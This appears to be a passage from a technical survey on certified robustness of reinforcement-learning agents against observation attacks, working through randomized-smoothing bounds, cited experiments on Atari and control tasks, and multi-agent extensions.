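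Averaging over many noisy copies at each step and then certifying the return with the adaptive theorem works badly, because of the rule for repeated looks. If the agent sees each observation through m independent noise samples, the effective noise in the theorem falls to σ/√m, and the guaranteed probability becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − √m B/σ). With 100 copies, this has the same effect as multiplying the attacker's budget B by ten. The agent may use the copies only to cancel noise, but the theorem also has to cover a policy that uses them to react to perturbations too small to show in a single copy. Averaging might raise p, but rarely by enough to offset the loss. With p = 90% and B = 0.5σ, the guarantee for a single copy is 78%. To match it, an agent that averaged 100 copies would need to succeed in all but about one in 270 million clean episodes.

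## Computing a guaranteed return from sampled episodes

To certify a smoothed policy, developers run it for many episodes with noise on its observations but no attacker, and record each return. The adaptive theorem converts the distribution of these returns into a lower bound on the policy's return under attack. The same episodes can be used for every budget B, since B enters only the last step of the calculation.

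The sampled episodes must have the same σ, mix of starting states and randomness as the deployed agent will encounter. The lower bound on return then applies to the average over starting states, whereas LoRE's bound applies to a single starting state.

### Win-or-lose tasks

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the expected return is the win rate. Kumar and colleagues certify it as follows:

1. Play m noisy episodes and count the wins.
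2. Calculate a lower confidence limit p on the win rate with the Clopper-Pearson method.
3. Report Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) as the guaranteed win rate under attack.

Suppose the agent wins 9,500 of 10,000 episodes and α = 0.05. The lower limit is 94.6%, which corresponds to a z value of 1.61. For B = σ, the guaranteed win rate is Φ(0.61), or about 73%. It falls to 35% for B = 2σ and 8% for B = 3σ. This procedure does not need to abstain because a guaranteed win rate of 35% is still informative, whereas a classifier's certificate fails once the top class can drop below one half.

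The same formula gives the largest budget B that still guarantees a required win rate. This agent is guaranteed to win at least 80% of its episodes if B is at most σ(1.61 − 0.84), or 0.77σ.

Developers often certify agents at several noise levels and deploy the one with the highest guaranteed return. The highest of several estimates is more likely than the others to be an overestimate, so developers should either divide α by the number of noise levels or certify the chosen agent again on fresh episodes.

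### Graded returns

When the return can take many values, "the return is above x" is a yes/no event for every threshold x. Adding up the probabilities of these events over all thresholds gives the mean:

E[R] = r_min + ∫ P(R > x) dx, with x running from r_min to r_max,

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest possible returns. The procedure therefore bounds the whole distribution:

1. Play m noisy episodes and compute, for each x, the share of returns at or below x.
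2. Add √(ln(2/α)/2m) to every share. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, the true probabilities are all below the results with a confidence of at least 1 − α.
3. Convert each resulting probability F into Φ(Φ⁻¹(F) + B/σ), the highest value it can reach under attack.
4. Subtract these values from 1, integrate over x, and add r_min.

With m = 10,000 and α = 0.05, the margin in step 2 is 1.4 percentage points. (The floor needs only an upper limit on the shares, for which ln(1/α) is enough. That would reduce the margin to 1.2 points.)

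For example, suppose an agent gets a return of 10 in 60% of the noisy episodes, 5 in 30% and 0 in 10%, so its mean return is 7.5. The attacker's budget is B = 0.5σ.

| Event | Share of noisy episodes | After the sampling margin | Guaranteed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of at least 5 | 90% | 88.6% | 76.0% |
| Return of 10 | 60% | 58.6% | 38.9% |

Each event adds 5 points to the return, so the guaranteed mean is 5 × 0.760 + 5 × 0.389, or about 5.7. With unlimited episodes it would be 5.9.

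The sampling margin can greatly lower the guaranteed mean if the worst possible return is far below any sampled return. Suppose all 10,000 episodes have a return of 100, but a crash would bring the return to −1,000. Under the DKW inequality, up to 1.4% of episodes could still end in a crash, and for B = σ the shift raises this share to 11%. The guaranteed mean is then about −25. If the return has no lower limit, there is no guarantee for the mean.

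### Separate estimates for each time step

In Cartpole, where each step with the pole up earns one point, Kumar and colleagues estimated the probability of earning the point at each of the 200 steps separately, shifted each estimate, and added the results. This gave slightly better lower bounds on the return than the DKW inequality did.

The two methods certify the same events, because the pole is still up at step t exactly when the return reaches t. They differ only in their confidence limits. The DKW margin is equally wide at every threshold. The Clopper-Pearson limits are each computed with α/200 so that all 200 hold simultaneously, and they become much narrower when the pole rarely falls.

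| Share of 10,000 episodes with the pole still up | Lower limit from DKW | Lower limit from Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48.6% | 48.3% |
| 90% | 88.6% | 88.9% |
| 100% | 98.6% | 99.9% |

The shift widens the difference in the last row. For B = 2σ, the guaranteed probability is 58% with the DKW limit and 87% with the Clopper-Pearson limit. Separate estimates are therefore most useful for agents that rarely fail and for budgets of several σ.

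They have a further advantage when the attacker has a cap of ε per step. The point at step t depends only on the first t observations, and the attacker's total perturbation of those is at most ε√t. Suppose the pole stayed up for 200 steps in all 10,000 episodes, and ε√200 = 2σ. Calculating the bound with a total perturbation of 2σ at every step guarantees a mean return of 175, while using ε√t at each step t guarantees 190. Neither policy smoothing nor CROP uses this refinement, but it follows directly from the adaptive theorem.

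### CROP's bound on the mean

Wu and colleagues subtract about 0.8ε√H/σ times the range of returns from the mean return, which is twice the largest loss that the adaptive theorem allows. The factor of two comes from their Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the mean can change as the perturbation grows. The rate of change in any direction is the average of R × z/σ², where R is the return and z is the noise in that direction. Wu and colleagues bound the size of R by the full range of returns. But z averages to zero, so subtracting the same number from every return doesn't change this average. Subtracting the midpoint of the range puts every return within half the range of zero, which lowers the constant to (r_max − r_min)/(σ√(2π)). The constant can't be any smaller, because an agent that wins exactly when one noise coordinate is below zero loses win rate at this speed when an attacker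 starts to push that coordinate up.

The bound is still loose with the corrected constant, because it assumes that the mean always falls at the fastest possible rate, which applies only near a probability of one half. For an agent that wins 95% of its noisy episodes, with a total budget of σ and no sampling error, CROP's formula guarantees a win rate of 15%. The corrected constant guarantees 55%, and the shift used in policy smoothing guarantees 74%.

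The loss is also proportional to the full range of returns in the game's specification, even if the agent's returns never come near the lower end. For an agent that always gets the highest return, the guarantee disappears once ε√H reaches 1.25σ. In a 500-step episode, this happens at ε = 0.056σ. Wu and colleagues recommend their percentile bound instead.

### CROP's bound on a percentile

CROP's lower bound on a percentile of the return is a smaller percentile of the clean returns, and which one depends on ε√H/σ. To estimate it, CROP sorts the m sampled returns and picks one low enough to be at or below this clean percentile with confidence 1 − α. The table gives the position of that return in the sorted list when bounding the median, with 10,000 episodes and α = 0.05.

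| ε√H/σ | Clean percentile that guarantees the median | Position in the sorted list, from the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31st | about 3,010th |
| 1 | 16th | about 1,530th |
| 2 | 2.3rd | about 200th |
| 3 | 0.13th | 8th |
| 4 | 0.003rd | none |

When ε√H/σ is 4, fewer than one clean episode in 30,000 has a return below the required percentile, so it takes about 95,000 episodes before even the lowest sampled return can serve as the guaranteed return. With 10,000 episodes, ε√H/σ can be at most 3.43. The per-step ε can then be up to 0.63σ in the 30-step Highway episodes, 0.24σ in 200 steps of Cartpole, and 0.15σ in 500 steps of an Atari game.

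Wu and colleagues describe this upper limit as usually sufficiently large, which is doubtful for Pong. Even at σ = 0.03, the top of the range that suited most of their Pong agents, the certificate can cover an ε of at most 0.0046. That is enough to change a single colour value in each frame by about one grey level.

They choose the position in the list with a normal approximation to the binomial distribution. The approximation is accurate in the middle of the list but slightly too optimistic at the end, where it can accept the lowest return with an error probability of nearly 7% instead of 5%. The exact binomial calculation is easy and avoids this problem.

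A percentile floor has two advantages over a floor on the mean: it needs no lower limit on the return, so a very rare crash can't make it uselessly low, and it is always a return that the agent received, such as a whole number of points. But it can change abruptly. In the example with returns of 10, 5 and 0, the guaranteed median, ignoring sampling error, remains 5 until ε√H reaches 1.28σ and then drops to 0. For win-or-lose tasks, the median shows only whether the agent is guaranteed to win at least half of its episodes, so the win rate is more useful.

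### Policy smoothing on four tasks

Kumar and colleagues tested their certificates on four tasks, computing each floor from 10,000 noisy episodes at 95% confidence. The last column of the table gives their evaluation time per episode multiplied by 10,000. All experiments ran on an Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics card.

| Task | Observation | Episode | Return | Time for 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
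| Pong, one round | Game image | About 100 steps | 1 for scoring, 0 for conceding | 1.1 to 1.3 hours |
| Freeway, hard mode | Game image | 250 steps | Game score | 3.8 hours |
| Cartpole | Four measurements of motion | Up to 200 steps | One point per step | 0.4 to 0.6 hours |
| Mountain Car | Position and speed | Up to 999 steps | 1 for reaching the goal, 0 otherwise | 1.9 to 2.5 hours |

The certificate applies to Mountain Car's continuous action, the acceleration, in the same way as to a button press because it uses only the return.

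For comparison, they used their budget-saving attack on agents trained and run without noise. They tried several thresholds for how harmful a wrong action must be before the attack uses budget to cause it. For each budget, they reported results at the most damaging threshold, averaged over 1,000 episodes (250 in Mountain Car).

Kumar and colleagues single out only Pong and Cartpole as tasks where the floor is above the undefended agent's attacked return. This result is less impressive if the undefended agent was unusually fragile. The main Cartpole agent used the last five observations, although a single one describes the complete state of the system. Kumar and colleagues also trained an agent on only the latest observation, and it withstood attacks much better without smoothing. They attribute the five-observation agent's weakness to its larger input, which has 20 numbers instead of four.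 At large budgets, the smoothed version of the simpler agent still had a floor above its undefended counterpart's attacked return, so the advantage doesn't depend on an unusually weak baseline.

They also attacked the smoothed agents, whose returns stayed far above the guaranteed values. The certificate may be loose for these games, but the attack may also have been weak. They estimated the agent's preferred action by averaging over 128 noise samples, while the agent acts on a single sample that the attacker can't predict. An attack that changes the preferred action on average may therefore fail to change the action the agent takes.

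### CROP's floors under attack

Wu and colleagues also used 10,000 noisy episodes per floor, and most of these experiments finished within three hours. The returns under attack never fell below either floor and were much closer to the median floor than to the mean floor.

In Freeway, agents trained with RadialRL and SA-MDP kept nearly the same median floor when σ and ε rose together. Raising both together doesn't change the relevant percentile, so the floor stays the same if the agent plays equally well with more noise. With ordinary training, heavier noise reduced the returns and therefore the floor. In Pong, the two versions of SA-MDP had the highest floors, each at a different σ.

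Wu and colleagues rank the floors from LoRE, their tree search, as tighter than the ones above. But the LoRE floors covered only 10 steps of Cartpole and 200 steps of the Atari games, while the percentile floor covered 200 and 500. The two methods also certify different agents, since LoRE's agent averages over thousands of noisy copies of its observation before each action. The ranking therefore doesn't show which method would give the better guarantee for a full episode.

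### Why the full game of Pong failed

In the full game of Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed return was lower than the undefended agent's return under attack. Kumar and colleagues give two reasons. First, the certificate allows for one perturbation that spoils all later reward. Second, to do the same damage in every round, the attacker needs a total budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the noise that the agent can tolerate doesn't grow with it.

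For example, suppose an agent wins 95% of rounds under noise, and the attacker can add a perturbation of size up to 0.5σ in each round. A certificate for one round guarantees a win rate of 87%. Over 25 rounds, the total perturbation can reach 0.5σ × √25 = 2.5σ, and a single event that has a 95% probability under noise without an attack has a guaranteed probability of only 20%.

This account leaves out that a total over many rounds is more predictable than a single round. Suppose the 25 rounds are independent and each win is worth one point, so the agent averages 23.75 points without an attack. If developers knew the exact distribution of the total, they could shift it by 2.5σ and guarantee a mean of 20.3 points. That is only about 1.5 points below the 21.8 the agent would average under the best possible attack on 25 independent rounds. The guarantee stays high because low totals are so rare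 without an attack that they remain fairly rare after the shift.

Sampling 10,000 episodes isn't enough to establish how rare low-scoring games are. The DKW margin allows for the agent scoring no points in 1.4% of clean games, and the shift raises this to 61%. The guaranteed mean drops from 20.3 points to 8.3. Separate Clopper-Pearson limits for the 25 thresholds would raise it to about 16. Kumar and colleagues used the DKW inequality for the full game, so sampling error may account for much of their failure. However, real rounds of Pong are not independent, and their agent may have been less reliable than the one in this example.

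Playing more episodes solves the problem only for games of moderate length. With 100 rounds, the budget in the example is 5σ, and it takes about ten million episodes before even the lowest sampled total can serve as a lower bound on the median. At about four seconds per game, the speed of the full-game experiments, playing them would take more than a year on one graphics card.

Certifying each round separately avoids this growth. But the floor for a round would then have to hold from every position in which a round can begin, because an attacker could use one round to leave the paddles badly placed for the next. This approach also requires a task that divides naturally into rounds, so it may not suit a robot that works continuously.

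### Later bounds on the return

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) replaces the thresholds with an optimisation problem. It uses an f-divergence, a type of measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to calculate how far an attacker with budget B can move the distribution of episodes. It then looks for the lowest mean return among all distributions within that distance. The dual is a convex problem with two unknowns, which standard software solves quickly. The method uses 1,000 noisy episodes to find good values for the unknowns and 10,000 fresh ones to compute the floor on the mean return, using Hoeffding's inequality to account for sampling error.

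For ℓ2 attacks, they use the hockey-stick divergence, which has a parameter λ. If an event has probability F in clean episodes, its probability under attack is at most λF + D, where D depends on λ and B/σ. As a function of F, this bound is a straight line that touches the adaptive theorem's curve, Φ(Φ⁻¹(F) + B/σ), at one point and lies above it everywhere else. In a win-or-lose task, the best λ puts that point at the agent's loss rate in clean episodes, so the two methods give the same bound. With graded returns, the same λ must be used for every return threshold, so the bound is looser than the adaptive theorem's at most thresholds.

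The agent with returns of 10, 5 and 0 illustrates the difference. Its mean return is 7.5 without an attack, and the table gives its guaranteed mean return for B = 0.5σ, assuming no sampling error.

| Method | Guaranteed mean return |
|---|---|
| Shifting the whole distribution, as in policy smoothing | 5.9 |
| Hockey-stick divergence with the best λ, as in ReCePS | 5.7 |
| Lipschitz bound with the corrected constant | 5.5 |
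| Lipschitz bound as in CROP | 3.5 |

Sampling error doesn't change the order of the first two, because Hoeffding's inequality and the DKW inequality give the same margin for the same number of episodes. Yet Mu and colleagues report higher guaranteed returns than policy smoothing at larger budgets, especially in Freeway. They argue that dividing the return into thresholds discards information. It does when there are few thresholds, because every return between two thresholds counts as the lower one. But the procedure of Kumar and colleagues can use every return in the sample as a threshold, and their worst-case game shows that no valid method can guarantee a higher mean from the same distribution. The reported gain therefore probably comes from how the comparison implemented policy smoothing, or from an error in one of the calculations.

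The gain also shrank as σ increased. Mu and colleagues suggest that noisier returns make their optimisation less accurate. A simpler explanation is that a larger σ reduces B/σ, which moves every method's floor closer to the clean mean. Their method was faster on Cartpole (0.016 seconds per budget, compared with 0.039), but this hardly matters when playing the episodes takes half an hour.

ReCePS also covers attackers with an ℓ1 budget B, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to all observations. For these attackers it uses total variation distance, the largest amount by which an attack can change the probability of any event. When B = σ, this distance is 38 percentage points, so an agent that wins 95% of clean episodes is guaranteed to win 57%. The ordinary certificate guarantees 74% for the same budget, and it also holds against ℓ1 attackers because a perturbation's Euclidean length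 is never greater than its ℓ1 length. No higher guarantee is possible for ℓ1 attacks, because the worst-case attack changes a single coordinate and so has the same length in both measures.

More recent work applies the same shift to different things. *CAMP in the Odyssey* still computes its lower bound on the expected return by integrating shifted probabilities over thresholds. It mainly contributes a way to train agents whose certificates cover larger perturbation budgets.

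The risk-adjusted score that Li and colleagues certify falls proportionally more under the shift than the mean does. In the example, the return after the shift is 10 with probability 40%, 5 with 38% and 0 with 22%. With β = −0.5, the risk-adjusted score falls by a third, from 4.1 without an attack to a guaranteed 2.8, while the mean falls by a fifth. The score falls more because it gives more weight to episodes with no reward, and the attack can double the share of those episodes.

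## Training, running and checking a smoothed model

The bounds in the previous sections take a smoothed model's performance under noise and subtract an allowance for the attack. Developers can therefore improve a guarantee by choosing a better σ or by training the base model to perform well under noise. Both choices also affect the model's performance when there is no attack.

### Choosing the noise level

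More noise reduces B/σ but also lowers the success rate without an attack. For example, an agent might win 99% of its episodes at σ = 0.1, 95% at σ = 0.2 and 75% at σ = 0.4. The table gives its guaranteed win rate, ignoring sampling error.

| Total budget B | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 95% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 87% | 66% |
| 0.2 | 63% | 74% | 57% |
| 0.4 | 5% | 36% | 37% |

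The best σ rises with the budget, so developers need a rough idea of the attacker's budget before they can choose it.

The noise an agent can tolerate also depends on the task. In the CROP experiments, some Freeway agents tolerated far more noise than the Pong agents. Results from *Breaking the Barrier*, which smoothed four Q-networks with σ = 0.1, suggest why. None of the networks had been trained for smoothing. In Freeway, all four scored 22.2, compared with 30 to 34 before smoothing, and three of them still scored about 22 under every attack. These agents had probably stopped responding to the picture and just kept walking forward. In Pong, the same four methods scored between −21.0 and −20.8, where −21 means losing every point. A Pong agent has to find a ball a few pixels wide and can't return it by always taking the same action.

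A high score under heavy noise is therefore weak evidence that a network can extract useful information from noisy observations. Comparing that score with the score of an agent that ignores its observations would show how much the network contributes.

### Training for noise

A network trained only on clean inputs usually does badly on noisy ones. The simplest remedy is to add the same noise during training, as Kumar and colleagues did. Another is to put a denoising network in front of the original one, as Chiang and colleagues did for object detection. The two networks together are then the base model, so the same bound applies.

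*Breaking the Barrier* criticises earlier smoothed agents for adding noise only when the agent plays, but policy smoothing also trained its agents with noise. The "previous smoothed agents" in the paper's comparisons are existing networks with noise added after training, so the comparisons mainly measure the benefit of training for noise. They don't show how the paper's agents compare with the policy-smoothing agents of Kumar and colleagues.

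Its method for discrete actions, S-DQN, keeps a trained Q-network fixed and trains a denoiser in front of it. The training objective has two parts. The first is the average squared difference between the denoised observation and the clean one. The second compares the Q-value of the denoised observation with the reward the agent then received plus the highest Q-value at the next, clean observation. A denoiser trained only on the first part could erase Pong's ball with little increase in error, since the ball covers few pixels. The second part penalises errors that change the Q-values. Training took about 12 hours, compared with 17 for RadialRL and 40 for SA-MDP, although S-DQN needs an already trained Q-network.

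The table gives average scores over five episodes, without an attack and under a gradient attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. The noise level σ was 0.1 in Pong and Freeway and 0.05 in RoadRunner.

| Agent | Pong, clean / attacked | Freeway, clean / attacked | RoadRunner, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21.0 / −21.0 | 34.0 / 0.0 | 48,000 / 0 |
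| Ordinary DQN, smoothed afterwards | −20.8 / −21.0 | 22.2 / 0.0 | 30,000 / 0 |
| S-DQN | 20.4 / 18.4 | 34.0 / 6.6 | 47,000 / 0 |
| RadialRL | 21.0 / −21.0 | 32.6 / 21.0 | 40,000 / 600 |
| RadialRL, smoothed afterwards | −21.0 / −21.0 | 22.2 / 22.2 | 13,000 / 3,000 |
| S-DQN built on RadialRL | 21.0 / 20.8 | 33.0 / 32.0 | 39,000 / 13,000 |

The denoiser restored almost all of the clean performance, so σ = 0.1 is too much noise for Pong only if the network hasn't learned to handle it. Robustness to attack was less consistent, and the best results came from building S-DQN on a network already trained for robustness.

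None of the scores under attack is certified. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame by 0.05 gives a perturbation of length 4.2, about 40 times the largest certified radius the paper reports for an action.

The paper also computes lower bounds on the return for agents that act on one noisy copy per step instead of taking a vote. At ε = 0.005 per step, a total budget of 2.5σ over 2,500 steps, S-DQN built on RadialRL had a lower bound of 18 in Pong. This is much better than policy smoothing achieved in long games, because the agent almost never loses a point without an attack.

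Some of the floors for RoadRunner are less reliable. With 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, even the lowest sampled return can serve as a floor on the median only up to B = 2.75σ, and the three largest RoadRunner budgets (3σ, 4σ and 5σ) are above that limit. The paper subtracts its margin for sampling error from the median before applying the shift, but the relevant uncertainty is in the very low percentile that the shift leads to.

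For continuous actions, the same paper trains the smoothed policy directly. Its method, S-PPO, takes the median of the network's outputs for several noisy copies of the input, during both training and use. On Walker, a simulated walking robot, smoothing an ordinary policy after training with σ = 0.2 reduced its return from 4,301 to 3,582, while S-PPO achieved 4,552. The percentile bound gives an interval for each component of the action, such as the force at one joint. For an attack of length 0.1, the combined (Euclidean) width of these intervals was about 0.6 for S-PPO and 1.0 for the policy smoothed after training. However, the strongest attack reduced S-PPO's return to 944. Adding the SA-MDP penalty during training kept it above 4,000.

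### A certificate for a policy that nobody runs

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* shows what can happen when smoothing lowers performance too much. Four agents share one policy and must each reach a goal on an 8 × 8 grid within 64 steps. Each agent sees the 5 × 5 cells around it, encoded as 75 zeros and ones that mark obstacles, other agents and the direction of its goal. The success rate is the share of agents that reach their goals.

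An ordinary policy had a success rate of 95.8% without an attack and 2.5% under the worst of 21 disturbances. Adversarial training raised the worst case to 59.2%. A second stage, based on MACER, raised it to 77.5%, with 95.0% success on clean observations. MACER estimates the certified radius during training and penalises the network when the radius is below a target. The weight on this penalty had to be small because a large weight made the policy nearly deterministic and stopped it exploring.

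Applying the penalty after training instead, to trajectories recorded from a finished policy, gave the largest average radius, 0.207, but a clean success rate of only 57.5%. The paper attributes the low success rate to the new policy reaching states that the recordings didn't include. With 500 samples and σ = 0.10, no radius can exceed about 0.22, so this policy must have chosen the same action for nearly all noisy copies in most states.

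Because smoothing with σ = 0.10 cut clean success to about 65%, the paper recommends deploying the policy without smoothing. The recommended policy's average radius of 0.141 applies only when it is smoothed, so it is useful for comparing training methods but is not a guarantee for the deployed agents. The radius is also small compared with the attacks in the study. Changing all 75 values by 0.2 gives a perturbation of length 1.7, about twelve times the radius.

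The drop to 65% may be avoidable. Since true observations contain only zeros and ones, rounding each value to 0 or 1, whichever is closer, would undo any change smaller than 0.5, including the gradient attacks at ε = 0.2 and 0.3. It would also remove nearly all the smoothing noise, because noise with σ = 0.10 pushes a value past the halfway point about once in 3.5 million draws. The study deliberately excluded any processing between the sensor and the policy. Rounding would not help, however, against a sensor that reports an obstacle in an empty cell, which is one of the faults that motivated the study. This error changes a value from 0 to 1, so its length is 1, and a radius of 0.141 doesn't cover it either.

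### Running costs

Policy smoothing does most of its computation in advance, while most other methods repeat theirs for every input. The table shows how many times the base model was run in experiments described so far.

| Method | To produce an output | To certify it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing | 1 per step | 10,000 episodes, played once |
| CROP's action certificates | 10,000 per step | The same runs |
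| SegCertify on street scenes | 100 to 500 per image | The same runs |
| Center smoothing on face boxes | About 10,000 per image | About 10,000 more |
| Ordinary smoothing on ImageNet | 50 per image | 1,950 more |
| Proxy certificate on ImageNet | 50 per image | 1 more |

Certifying a policy-smoothing agent on Pong takes about a million runs of the network, because it requires about 10,000 rounds of about 100 steps each. An agent that averages 10,000 noisy copies per step needs as many runs to play a single round, and center smoothing needs as many for 50 photographs. The policy-smoothing certificate gives an average over episodes, so it can't be used to identify which observations are risky.

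### Cheaper tests with an average guarantee

The proxy certificate in the table, by Zargarbashi and colleagues, replaces a precise estimate of the class probability with a simple test. For example, the test might run the network on one noisy copy of the input and approve the prediction if the top score is above a threshold. They set the threshold using unlabelled examples, so that false approvals stay below a chosen rate. One version lowers this rate to allow for an attack. Under the Gaussian bound with σ = 0.5, an attack of length 0.14 can raise an error rate from 2.7% to 5%, so keeping false approvals under attack below 5% requires a calibrated rate of at most 2.7%.

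Developers can also use the proxy as a first check and run the full certificate only on the images it rejects. This combination approved 72% of images, slightly more than the full certificate alone, and took an average of 829 runs. Because some approvals come from the proxy, the guarantee still holds only on average over future inputs.

The method requires calibration examples from the same distribution as the clean inputs the system will receive. This makes it hard to apply to an agent's individual actions. Once an attack causes one wrong action, the agent may reach states it would rarely visit otherwise, where its true observations no longer resemble the calibration examples.

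### Discarding impossible inputs

Gaussian noise can produce inputs that cannot occur, such as a negative brightness or a robot position inside a wall. Moving such an input to the nearest possible one keeps the usual certified radius valid, because this step can count as part of the base model. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that discarding the noisy copy and drawing another can make that radius false.

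Suppose a system discards 90% of its noisy copies, and 90% of the rest get the label "cat". An attack can change which copies the system keeps as well as how the model labels them, so the Gaussian bound applies to the event "the system keeps the copy and labels it cat", which has a probability of only 9%. The bound therefore doesn't support the radius of 1.28σ that the usual formula gives with p = 0.9.

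In their simplest counterexample, the input is a single number and σ = 1. The system keeps a noisy copy only if it is below −1, where the label is 0, or above 1, where the label is 1. At an input of −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6% of the votes from the kept copies, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the majority label changes at zero, which is only 0.1 away.

The usual formula remains valid if the set of permitted inputs is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two permitted inputs stays inside the set. Limits on each pixel's brightness satisfy this condition. The free space around an obstacle usually doesn't, and neither do many filters that discard low-confidence predictions. For these cases, Khilji and colleagues count discarded copies in the total and certify the probability that a copy is both kept and given the label. In the cat example, if the remaining 1% of copies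 are kept and labelled "dog", the radius is

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.09) − Φ⁻¹(0.01)) ≈ 0.49σ.

The correction changes only the certificate, so the predictions stay the same and the model needs no extra runs. In the counterexample, it gives a radius of exactly 0.1. For some filters, a limit on how widely the surviving copies can spread gives a larger valid radius. Without such information, the votes among surviving copies can't establish any radius, because for any majority short of unanimity there is a filter that puts the decision boundary arbitrarily close to the input. This problem also occurs in practice, as label changes were found inside the supposedly certified radii of a released system with a confidence filter.

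### Attacking a smoothed agent

An attack gives an upper limit on the agent's worst-case return, and a certificate gives a lower limit. If an attack within the budget brings the average return below the certified limit, there is an error in the proof, the code or the sampling, but testers need to run enough episodes to rule out chance. An agent with a guaranteed win rate of 78% has up to about a 4% chance of winning 70 or fewer of 100 episodes, whereas 700 wins in 1,000 would be strong evidence of an error.

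When the return stays above the floor, the bound may be loose or the attack may be weak. Ordinary gradient attacks are often weak against smoothed agents because they compute gradients without noise, while the agent acts on noisy observations. *Breaking the Barrier* adds fresh noise before each gradient step. In Freeway, the ordinary attack reduced S-DQN's score only from 34.0 to 32.0, but the version with noise reduced it to 6.6. The two versions performed about equally well against the paper's continuous-control agents.

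Extra steps and restarts don't guarantee a stronger attack. In the path-finding study, a single-step attack at ε = 0.20 reduced the ordinary policy's success to 2.5%, while a ten-step attack at the same ε left it at 72.5%, even taking the worst result from five random starts. A real attacker could use the single-step attack, so the 72.5% isn't evidence of robustness. A larger budget can't make an optimal attacker less effective, so scores that rise with the attacker's budget are another warning sign. S-DQN scored 16.6 in Pong when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.04 and 18.4 at 0.05, though chance may explain the difference because each score comes from only five episodes.

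A useful test of a smoothed agent tries several attacks, averages gradients over many noise samples, and reports the lowest return. For policy smoothing, it should also let the attacker save its budget for important steps. Even then, a gap between the lowest return and the certified floor may reflect either a weak attack or a loose bound. To show that the bound is loose for a particular agent, researchers need a better proof or an exhaustive search that establishes a higher floor.

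### Checks for someone else's certificate

- Compare the certified model with the deployed one. The noise level, the number of noisy copies, and any denoising, clipping or filtering must match.
- Convert the budget into physical terms, such as grey levels per pixel in every frame, and compare it with what an attacker could do.
- Look up the smoothed model's clean performance, and compare it with a model that ignores its input.
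- Check that there were enough samples. A floor on the median at B = 3σ needs at least 2,200 episodes for 95% confidence.
- Find out whether the developers chose σ or the model using the same samples that they used for the certificate.
- If the system discards noisy inputs, check that the discarded ones still count in the total.
- Ask whether the guarantee holds for each input or only on average, and whether it covers an adaptive adversary.
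- If the evidence includes attack tests, check that the attacks accounted for the smoothing noise and stayed within the certified budget.

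## When the attacker changes something other than one agent's observations

The Gaussian bound requires noise on whatever the attacker changes and a limit on the ℓ2 norm of the change. A team of agents can meet both conditions, because each agent can add noise to its own observations. But a forged message or training record may differ from the original by any amount. Certificates against forgery therefore assume a limit on how many messages or records the attacker changes, and usually rely on votes.

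### Several agents with noisy observations

In a cooperative team, each agent picks an action from its own observation, and all agents share one reward. We could certify the team's joint action as a single label. But if each of ten agents independently takes its usual action in 90% of the noisy copies, all ten do so together in only 35%. If each agent has only one alternative action, the certified radius is about 0.69σ.

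*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* instead certifies each agent's vote separately, which gives a radius of 1.28σ per agent in this example. If the attacker changes each agent's observation by less than the smallest radius in the team, no agent changes its action.

Certifying each agent separately at each step means that four agents over 200 steps need 800 certificates, any of which could be wrong. The paper uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of wrong certificates among those issued rather than the chance of issuing at least one wrong certificate. The paper also multiplies each agent's p-value by an estimate of how much the agent's action matters to the team's reward. An agent with little influence can therefore pass the test with weaker evidence, and one with an estimated influence of zero passes with no evidence.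 Agents that fail the test don't count towards the reported radius, so it may not cover the whole team.

SegCertify's stricter Bonferroni correction would have reduced the certified radius only slightly. With 10,000 noisy copies and α = 0.01, an agent that always votes the same way has a radius of 3.31σ when tested alone. Dividing α by 800 reduces this to 3.05σ.

For the team's reward, the paper uses a tree search like the one in CROP. Where an agent fails its test, the search follows that agent's two most frequent actions. In the published pseudocode, the radius at such a state is the largest at which these two actions together keep at least half of the votes. A third action could still win, with 45% of the votes against their 30% and 25%. Requiring the two actions to keep at least two-thirds of the votes would rule this out.

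The experiments compared two training methods. VDN adds up the agents' individual value estimates, while QMIX uses a neural network to combine them. The table gives the results for σ = 0.1.

| Team | Agents | Radius for each observation | Reward floor | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDN, Checkers | 2 | 0.031 | 79.84 | 79.84 |
| QMIX, Checkers | 2 | 0.038 | 19.96 | 19.96 |
| VDN, Switch | 4 | 0.036 | 14.0 | 14.4 |
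| QMIX, Switch | 4 | 0.038 | −20 | −20 |

The QMIX teams had slightly larger radii but much lower rewards, so their stable behavior was mostly poor play. In Checkers, one VDN agent had a much larger radius than the other. The paper attributes this to VDN letting one agent settle for a simple strategy once its partner has learned a useful one. With a single agent in Freeway, the method certified higher rewards than CROP's search did, which is consistent with the advantage of votes over averaged Q-values.

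Policy smoothing also extends to teams, although neither paper makes this argument. The adaptive theorem allows any environment and any policy, so we can treat the team as one agent whose observation concatenates those of its members. If an attacker can change each of N observations by ε at each of H steps, the total budget is ε√(NH). In the earlier example with ε = 0.01, σ = 0.2 and 100 steps, the guarantee was 78% for a single agent, and it is 61% for a team of four that also succeeds in 90% of clean episodes. This approach doesn't need a correction for the number of agents or a deterministic environment.

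### Forged messages

Agents that share what they see can usually act better, but an attacker may then mislead one agent through another's messages. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) considers a team of N agents in which each receives N − 1 messages per step. The attacker can arbitrarily rewrite up to C of the messages to an agent, where C is less than (N − 1)/2.

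Their defence, Ablated Message Ensemble, uses no Gaussian noise:

1. Train a policy that acts on its own observations and k randomly chosen messages.
2. In use, run the policy on every possible set of k messages.
3. Take the most common action. If actions are continuous, take the median of each component.

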